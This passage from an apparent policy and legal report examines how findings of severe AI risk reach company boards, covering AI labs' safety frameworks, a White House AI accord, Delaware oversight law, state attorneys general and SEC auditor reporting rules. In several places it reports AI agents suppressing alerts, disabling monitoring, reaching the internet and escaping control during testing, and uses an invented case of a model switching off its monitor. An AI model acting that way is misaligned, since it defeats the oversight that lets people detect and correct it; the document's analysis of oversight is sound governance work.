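Some of Anthropic's duties, including one to seek outside review, begin only when the company itself concludes that its models have reached a stated level of capability. One such threshold concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate, plausibly because of automated research. Once a model crosses this threshold, any Risk Report on it with significant redactions must go to an outside reviewer.

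This judgement was in dispute in November 2026. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August Risk Report and about 11 weeks of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold for faster AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that the day before the filing it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

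METR also thought the public Risk Report understated how much Anthropic's work had sped up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

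The episode is evidence that a vague trigger leaves room for months of honest disagreement. A specific trigger, such as "a model switched off its monitor", would leave much less. Nothing in the episode shows that Anthropic suppressed a finding. It invited the reviewers in, and it admits in the policy that the threshold has been hard to define.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives directors considerable power but guarantees them little information. In the April 2025 version, which Charnock and colleagues still cited after the Hugging Face attack, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.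 But the framework does not list any findings that must go to the committee, so directors might not know which decisions to review.

Employees can report a suspected breach of the framework under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024. In the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate, but it does not promise to tell its directors about the report. Anthropic's written promise is clearly stronger in this respect. Even if the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had made a formal complaint, they would have had no assurance that it would reach the board.

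In February 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research division, published a version of its Frontier Safety Framework that required a response plan for any model that reached an alert threshold. The plan went for approval to company committees such as the AGI Safety Council, not to a board of directors. If a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google would "aim to" share information with the authorities. This wording let Google decide against telling a government without clearly breaking its word. Google has since revised the framework.

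The companies make similarly cautious promises about outside testing, and each company decides when its promise applies. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to work with independent evaluators "when available and feasible", while Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use them "as appropriate".

### Who can rewrite the promises

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, under the 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them. Anthropic's arrangement is safer because executives cannot drop a promise they find inconvenient without the directors knowing.

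These promises have not been permanent. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. According to GovAI, the company promised in the original version to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It now promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause alone, careless ones will set the pace. That is a serious argument, but the company dropped its original promise to pause as the capabilities that promise was written for came closer.

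A smaller change shows how this can happen without bad faith. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months. The company explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed, less thorough tests, which is plausible. But an employee who relies on a published deadline has to accept that her employer may extend it after missing it.

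Anthropic at least records each change and explains it publicly. If an escalation promise also kept any change from taking effect for 90 days, it would stay in force during a dispute over a particular launch.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has compared these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, it quotes the relevant text and explains the reasoning.

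Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which covers decision-making, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, the median was 20%. Yet a company that matched the best of the twelve on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, a wider gap than for any other part of the frameworks. Companies therefore have little reason to say that better governance is impractical, since competitors have already promised most of it.

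The results on independent oversight were especially poor. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, three companies scored 25%, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the rest. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which means having staff who independently check whether the company follows its own rules. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. In the invented company, such a gap could leave the evaluator unsure whom she had to convince.

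Arrangements for speaking up come under risk culture, which is only one part of the governance score. A company with a good reporting channel could still get a low governance score because it had no risk officer or internal audit.

The scores also measure what companies have written down, not what they do. A company whose staff regularly phone directors about safety would get no credit unless its framework mentioned this, while a company with an excellent written channel would score well even if everyone was afraid to use it. The researchers mainly checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and scoring involved judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the work they used as their benchmark. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so its scores are better evidence of industry-wide weaknesses than of how the companies rank today.

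### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

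The signatories agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as follows:

- Controls within the company monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
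- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this work and makes sure that the company fixes what the others find.

The board committee matters most for escalation. As worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord requires it to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" as well as from the internal and external auditors. If the teams' reports do not have to go through the chief executive, they could give directors a second way to learn of problems. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes any problems, which is more than an escalation rule would require.

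But the accord leaves out most of what would make that route reliable. The table compares the accord with Anthropic's process for reporting breaches of its policy, using the parts of an escalation rule from the invented case.

| Part | Anthropic's process | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible breach of the policy | None stated |
| Person bound | The company | The company |
| Recipient | An executive, then the board | A board committee |
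| Time limit | Quarterly, or "promptly" for a confirmed and material risk | None |
| Second route | A choice of executives, or a director if the complaint is about the responsible officer | Auditors and control teams report to the committee |
| Record | The company documents the report and its findings | None |
| Sanction | Corrective action that the company chooses | None |

In the invented company, the evaluator's team would report to the committee, but her team lead would probably write the reports. The accord doesn't give her a right to contact the committee herself. It doesn't specify which findings the team must report or how soon, and it doesn't bar executives from editing a report before directors see it.

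The accord also gives reports no channel to government. A committee that learned of a grave danger and did nothing would not have to tell any authority. The accord creates no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets no common testing method or auditor, so each company can choose who will judge it. The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that doing so could expose them to claims under competition law.

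State law is already firmer on auditing. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year. Crowell & Moring describe new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. If the accord's signatories had to use validated auditors, the word "independent" would have a clearer meaning.

By early December 2026 the main evidence of implementation was a timetable. Officials and the six companies met on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

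- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The committee therefore has the weakest commitment of the four layers. It could meet as late as four months after the signing. The dates still improve on the accord itself, because anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor's worst finding reached the directors.

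### Escalation by evaluators inside the company

An outside auditor who reads only what a company sends may never learn that a report existed. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedding evaluators inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have committed to hosting them. McCandlish described METR's November review as separate from that commitment.

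Findings would follow the route that Charnock and colleagues favour, from a senior safety employee to an oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to government. The company would make the senior employee formally accountable for reviewing each finding and overseeing the response. The oversight body could be the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Findings would go to government only after the company's own governance had failed to address a concern.

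To support these steps, the evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would respond with a list of the recommendations it intends to adopt. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. An executive who ignored a finding would know that the public might read about it within three months. Quarterly publication would still have been too slow for the evaluator's two pages, but an embedded assessor who had read them could have taken them to the senior employee the same day.

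Charnock and colleagues are wary of evaluators reporting to government while the scheme remains voluntary, because companies might respond by shutting them out. Evaluators could lose access after a single report and miss whatever they might have found later. Charnock and colleagues expect external accountability to become stronger as the practice matures.

Their caution is reasonable, but if executives know that an evaluator will almost never go outside the company, the evaluator has little leverage when the board sides with the executives. A narrow agreement made in advance could reduce this problem. For example, the contract might let the evaluator notify a named agency if the board had known about an uncontained model for 30 days and had not acted. A company could accept that more easily than an open-ended right to call the authorities, and a refusal would be informative.

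Past assessments show how much evaluators depend on the company hosting them. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access data from the affected infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A legal right of access would let evaluators be firmer about escalation because the company could not respond by shutting them out.

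### When a broken promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices in the United States. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

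The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled, and in 2012 the FTC issued an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so an AI company that falsely promised to send severe findings to its board would probably face an order first and a fine only if it broke the order.

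The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A false claim that a company monitors all its agents could easily influence a business deciding whether to buy them. It is less clear that people choose a chatbot because its maker promises to brief directors. The FTC could easily check a promise like "We will notify the board within 72 hours" against the facts, but a company that says it "aims to" notify the board has misled people only if it never had that aim.

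The same law could give the White House accord some indirect force. The accord contains no penalties, but a signatory that advertised an independent board committee it did not have would be making a false statement of fact. It is unclear whether the FTC would act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the federal task force that Trump created in October to keep America ahead in AI, but Crowell & Moring lists the FTC among the authorities that are investigating harms from AI more aggressively.

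State attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer-protection laws. A private person suing under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice, which would be hard to show for a hidden safety report. SB 53 more directly bans a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its frontier AI framework. But Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so it could argue that this ban does not cover promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the compliance document contains no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If he is right, the promises most relevant to the evaluator's finding are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is harder for California to enforce.

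Contract law usually requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise, so a policy on a website rarely binds the company to the general public. A large customer could make the promise binding by writing it into a purchase agreement. A bank buying access to a model could require the developer to show its board any finding that the model had evaded monitoring, and reserve the right to cancel if the developer hid one. An embedded evaluator's contract could likewise guarantee access to the board committee. The evaluator might recover little money if the company broke that promise, so a right to publicize the breach would be more useful than a right to damages.

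Employees do give their work in return for a company's promises. California courts can treat an employer's written policies as part of the employment contract, depending on the wording and the circumstances. A promise not to retaliate against people who report safety concerns might therefore bind the company even where no whistleblower law applies. But in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an employer could end a job-security policy with no fixed duration if it had kept the policy for a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice and left alone any benefits employees had already earned. An evaluator who reported a danger while a promise not to retaliate was in force would have a much better claim than one who reported after the company had withdrawn it.

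## Delaware company law: what a board must hear and what managers may decide

A company can't withdraw the duties that company law places on its directors, though it can withdraw a promise to tell them about severe findings. Those duties come from the state where the company chose to incorporate, or register as a legal entity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all chose Delaware. Delaware courts give boards and executives wide freedom over business decisions but expect directors to make some effort to learn what is going wrong.

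### The business judgment rule and the duty of oversight

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a decision on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. If the invented company's directors had read the evaluator's two pages, questioned her for an hour and launched the model anyway, the rule would almost certainly have protected them, even if the model later caused a disaster.

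But the rule protects decisions, and directors who never saw the two pages made no decision about them. For what directors fail to learn, Delaware has a separate duty of oversight. The Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, set it out in *In re Caremark* in 1996, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board’s Response to Red Flags* describes two ways to breach it:

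- No system: the directors utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- Ignored warnings: the directors have a system but consciously fail to oversee the business. Usually the claim is that the system produced red flags, meaning signs of serious trouble, and that the directors did nothing about them.

Both require bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough.

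In *Stone*, shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff did not report suspicious transactions to the government. The shareholders lost because the directors had set up a reasonable reporting system, and the staff's failure to use it did not prove bad faith by the board. By the same reasoning, a manager who suppresses a report inside a reasonable system does not make the directors liable.

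### Blue Bell's listeria reports

In 2015 three people died after eating ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries that was contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Blue Bell recalled every product, shut down production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, sued the directors for failing in their duty of oversight.

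Marchand's case depended on what was missing from the board's records. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. Marchand alleged that the minutes of that year's board meetings mentioned none of them, and that the board had no food safety committee, no set time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to bring such results to it. The directors answered that the company followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations.

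The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, but all five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court voted to revive it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). They reasoned that following regulations and discussing operations did not show that the directors had tried to monitor food safety themselves. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, judges assume that the alleged facts are true and ask whether they could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had breached a duty. The case later settled for $60 million. Blue Bell was a private company, so the duty does not depend on a stock market listing.

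*Marchand* is probably the closest Delaware law comes to an escalation rule. Directors must try to set up a process that brings them the most important safety information, but the court left the design to them. A quarterly food safety briefing might have met this requirement, and a manager could still have left the ten reports out of the briefing.

### Boeing and McDonald's

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing's shareholders made both kinds of oversight claim, alleging that the board had set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and then ignored red flags before the second (The D&O Diary, 2021). In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery allowed most of the claims against the directors to proceed. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing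 Company Derivative Litigation*.

Boeing's directors had occasionally heard about safety, but Zurn did not accept this as a reporting system because managers chose when to raise the subject and mostly passed on favourable news. Employees also had no way to bring safety complaints to the board. The ruling supports the view that a board cannot rely on whatever managers decide to tell it.

The shareholders also had unusually good evidence of bad faith. Directors had publicly claimed to do safety monitoring that, according to the complaint, they had not done, which suggested that they knew what they should have been doing. The case settled for $237.5 million before trial, and insurers paid.

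In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held in the McDonald's litigation that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, though theirs is normally limited to their own areas of responsibility. Shareholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, the executive in charge of human resources, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed colleagues himself. Laster refused to dismiss the claim, rejecting Fairhurst's argument that only directors have this duty. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* explains that the officers' duty includes reporting credible warning signs upward.

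In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors. The shareholders had pleaded enough to suggest that the directors knew of the harassment problem, but the directors had responded to it, and the facts did not suggest bad faith. *New McDonald's Opinion Provides Directors a Playbook for Responding to "Red Flags"*, a law firm's note by Zalka, Pooler and Glasser (2023), treats the decision as a guide for boards in the same position. The two rulings suggest that Delaware judges tolerate an imperfect response much more readily than an executive who does not act on a warning.

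The officers' duty still leaves a large gap. According to LexPlug's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation Case Brief*, an officer must address red flags or report them upward, and is liable only for bad faith. An OpenAI executive who received the two employees' emails about poor monitoring could say he had addressed them by deciding the monitoring was good enough. In the invented company, the team lead is not an officer, so the duty does not apply to him.

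### Whether these cases protect a severe-risk report

The oversight duty is strongest for the issues that matter most to a company's business. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) calls these issues "mission critical". Food safety clearly qualified at Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Model safety should also qualify at a company whose main product is a frontier model, particularly if the company warns that its models could cause a catastrophe. In early October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which is close to what the evaluator found. After that report, its directors could hardly argue that monitoring was a minor technical matter. Alphabet's directors would have a better argument, because most of the company's revenue comes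 from advertising.

A more serious difficulty is that Delaware judges distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because judging such risks is part of running a bank. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed safety regulations, but AI companies have far fewer. SB 53 and the EU AI Act therefore have a useful side effect, since each new legal duty on model safety gives directors another compliance matter they must try to hear about.

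A 2022 ruling on the software company SolarWinds is a discouraging precedent. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates that the company sent to thousands of customers. Shareholders alleged that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years, although it had assigned the subject to committees. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case because poor reporting by a committee was not evidence of bad faith. OpenAI has a board committee for safety, so a claim that the company had no system for overseeing safety would probably fail even if the committee rarely heard anything important. The committees required by the White House accord would give directors at the other signatories a similar defence.

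Few people can bring these claims. A shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless, for example because at least half the directors face a substantial risk of liability. Evaluators who own no shares cannot bring these claims, and neither can members of the public harmed by the model.

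A claim also requires that the company suffered a loss. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the successful claims as following a "corporate trauma". The forty-minute monitoring gap caused the invented company no loss, so there would be no damages to recover. Before a disaster, the duty brings a report to the board only if directors or executives worry about being sued later.

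### Proving what the board did not hear

Marchand and the Boeing shareholders built their complaints from company records, which Section 220 of Delaware's company statute lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose. Weil (2021) notes that in the Boeing case, Zurn inferred that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if Boeing had not produced it. This gives boards a strong reason to record what they do about safety.

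In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can now normally get only the formal records listed in the statute, such as board minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. To get more, such as a manager's emails, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

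The change should do little to weaken a claim like Marchand's, where silence in the minutes was the main evidence. But it makes suppression much harder to prove, because a suppressed report never entered the board's papers. It also gives an executive who expects a lawsuit a reason to keep an alarming report out of them. Shareholders can demand emails once a suit has survived a motion to dismiss, but many suits will never get that far. The best evidence may come from outside the inspection process, as the two OpenAI employees' messages did.

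Courts across the United States normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties, so a company can choose different rules by incorporating in another state. In Nevada, directors and officers are generally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies, and some others, bar shareholders from bringing suits of this kind unless they hold a set share of the stock, which can be as high as 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion in shares. SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, is incorporated in Texas.

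### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

Delaware's attorney general also supervises OpenAI, because a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that in Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in California.

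In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on terms that let the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require safety measures and halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings.

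The two agreements are much weaker on what anyone must tell the committee or the attorneys general.

| Event | Who must hear of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the foundation's rights, or a move of headquarters out of California | California's attorney general | At least 21 days before the foundation consents |
| A material change to the committee's authority | California's attorney general | In advance |
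| A significant change in corporate governance | Delaware's attorney general | In advance |
| The company's board receives information on AI safety or security | The committee's chair | No time stated |
| A model escapes from a test or evades monitoring | Nobody named | No time stated |

The chair has a right to the safety information that the company's directors receive, so if managers tell the directors nothing, these terms give him no right to hear anything either. Senior OpenAI staff must also be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and the company must give his office timely information about its operations. The attorney general could ask about incidents at these meetings, but OpenAI has no express duty to raise them. When OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet in May 2026, the terms did not specifically require them to tell Kolter or either attorney general.

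Under one of the terms, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The text does not place the same restriction on executives, so sending the two employees' warning up to the directors would have been especially valuable. The directors could have put the release schedule first, as the executives did, only by arguing that a prompt release served the mission.

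Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. One of them, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the foundation's control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Executives made the decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision does not show the foundation using its powers.

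### The attorneys general return

After the Hugging Face attack, both states used their legal powers to get information that the 2025 terms had not clearly required OpenAI to volunteer. Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served one too.

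California sued the foundation and the company on 16 November. The most relevant allegation, reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been trivial. It is also unclear how many the directors knew about. But if the allegation is true, the gap is further evidence that managers used their freedom to decide what outsiders heard.

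The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, not a breach of the directors' duties. California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It could count many more violations, for instance by treating misleading statements to different users as separate ones.

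OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also pointed to the detailed reports it had published since the attack. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### The case for management discretion

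The best defence of management discretion is that hindsight makes a warning look more obvious than it was. After a disaster, a judge sees the one warning that came true. The executive who received it may have had fifty others that looked just as serious and came to nothing. If courts punished every wrong guess, executives would have to treat every serious-looking warning as true.

Investors also want companies to take risks, because they can spread their money across many companies so that one failure need not ruin them. A director who could lose her house over one bad launch, and would gain little from a good one, would reject many launches that were worth the risk. Some of those launches would improve safety. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help defenders fix them before attackers use them.

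Managers usually know more than directors and can act faster. Outside directors may meet only a few times a year, while executives work with the engineers every day. If the OpenAI responders who stopped the tests in July had waited for a committee to meet, they would have made things worse.

Escalation may also weaken responsibility. A manager who can send every doubt to the board has less reason to resolve it himself, and if something goes wrong he can say that the board knew. The board may not act either, because it sees a capable manager handling the matter.

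These arguments strongly support letting managers and directors choose the response to a warning. Suppose a company receives 20 severe-risk reports a year and only one describes a real danger. A rule that delayed a launch by two weeks for each report would cause 40 weeks of delay, 38 of them for false alarms. Delays that long would also give managers a strong reason to stop anyone from calling a report severe.

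The arguments are much weaker when used to defend letting managers decide who is told. If a committee spent an hour on each of the 20 reports, that would take 20 hours a year. A judge doesn't need hindsight to check whether a document reached a committee by a certain date. Telling the directors need not slow the response, since a manager can stop a test first and report it afterwards. And shareholders can't rely on the board to decide how much risk the company should take if executives hide the risks from the directors.

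The worry about responsibility applies to both kinds of discretion. A rule could reduce this worry by requiring the manager to send his own recommendation with the report. He would then remain answerable for his judgement, and the directors could draw on his knowledge.

Someone has to sort reports before they reach the board, because directors who receive 500 unsorted reports may understand less than directors who receive the five most important. A defender of managers' discretion could argue that this sorting is itself a business judgement. But the manager who does it is often the person whose work the report criticises.

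The board can decide what it wants to hear. Delaware law places the management of a company under its board's direction, so executives have no independent right to keep information from the directors. A board could already pass a resolution requiring that its safety committee receive, within 72 hours and in the author's own words, any finding that a model had evaded monitoring. An executive who withheld such a finding would be disobeying a direct instruction, which is far easier to prove than bad faith.

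The same board could repeal such a resolution the next month. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could make it more durable by adding it to the 2025 terms. California's memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over it.

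## US securities law: auditors and lawyers who must go over management's head

In 1995 Congress passed an escalation rule for corporate lawbreaking, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. Because it is a federal statute, a company's board cannot repeal it, as it could its own resolution. The rule requires a company's auditor, the outside accounting firm that checks its published accounts, to report certain findings to the directors, not just to managers. If the directors then fail to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the auditor must do so.

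### From the auditor to the SEC

The duty begins when the auditor becomes aware of information suggesting that the company has or may have committed an illegal act. Section 10A defines an illegal act as any breach of a law or binding regulation, so the term covers much more than accounting fraud. The matter then moves up in five steps.

| Step | Who must do what | Time limit | What managers can no longer do |
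|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely and considers its effect on the accounts, including possible fines and damages | None stated | End the inquiry by calling the sum too small to matter |
| 2 | The auditor tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential | As soon as practicable | Keep the matter from the directors |
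| 3 | If the act has a material effect on the accounts, nobody has put it right, and this would probably change the auditor's opinion or make it resign, the auditor reports directly to the board | As soon as practicable | Soften the report on its way up |
| 4 | The company notifies the SEC and sends the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day | Persuade the directors to handle it privately |
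| 5 | If the copy does not arrive, the auditor sends its own report to the SEC | One further business day | Stop the report by stopping the company's notice |

Because of the copy in step 4, the auditor does not have to investigate whether the company told the SEC. If the company does nothing and no copy arrives by the end of the business day, Section 10A requires the auditor to act, and the auditor's report goes to the SEC. In the invented company, the evaluator's report got no further than the team lead, who did nothing.

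At step 5 the auditor may resign instead, but it must still send the SEC its report by the same deadline. Without this requirement, a company could push its auditor into leaving quietly. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send the report, and anyone else who caused the failure.

The only legitimate way for managers to stop the process is to fix the problem before step 3. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) argues that the reporting requirement gives auditors leverage to make them do so. Managers can also stop the process illegitimately, by hiding evidence from the auditor or persuading the auditor that an act is immaterial or that a weak remedy is good enough.

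Section 10A already applies to AI companies with publicly traded shares, and it can apply to a developer that has filed to sell shares but has not started trading. If an auditor learned that such a company had illegally failed to report a critical safety incident to California, the auditor would have to make sure the audit committee knew, unless the breach was clearly inconsequential. The matter would probably go no further, because SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue and would rarely have a material effect on the accounts. A fine under the EU AI Act, at up to 3% of turnover, could more easily bring a case to the SEC. A danger that involved no illegal act would not start this process.

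### About five reports a year

Auditors and companies have rarely used the later steps. According to the SEC, they have filed about five reports a year over 29 years.

The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, twice examined why there were so few reports. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000) counted six by December 1999. SEC officials gave several possible reasons, including that managers had resolved problems in time and that auditors had decided no report was necessary. The accountants' professional body accepted only the first reason. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) counted 29 reports by May 2003 and found that the accountants' explanation had not changed. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the review, called the numbers abysmal in a statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

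A low number of reports to the SEC could mean that the threat of a report makes managers fix problems, or that auditors avoid the conclusions that would oblige them to report.

There is some evidence that auditors avoided reporting. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for allegedly failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. Five of the six settled cases ended in suspensions of one to ten years, and the other in fines. The SEC could act only on the failures it discovered, so the true number of failures was probably higher. The SEC was also handling about 600 enforcement cases a year, about 138 of them involving accounting or auditing, but received about seven Section 10A reports a year. This comparison is weaker evidence, because in many of those cases the auditor may not have known of any illegal act, or management may have corrected it.

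The evidence for deterrence is mostly statements by the people involved. A better test would count the warnings that auditors give audit committees at step 2 and check how often the company then fixes the problem. If there were thousands of warnings and most led to a remedy, five reports a year would be a sign of success. A similar rule for AI should require someone to keep that count, which Section 10A does not.

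The reports the SEC did receive were useful. Of the 29 companies named by May 2003, eight had already faced SEC action and ten were under active investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because it was satisfied that the company had corrected the problem. The rule clearly has not overwhelmed regulators with false alarms, which defenders of management discretion worry escalation rules will do. But its high threshold may mean that many problems go unreported.

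### Lawyers must report up but need not report out

Executives often ask lawyers about a legal problem before an auditor finds it. In 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress told the SEC to set standards for lawyers who represent companies before the agency. The SEC did so in Part 205 of Title 17 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012).

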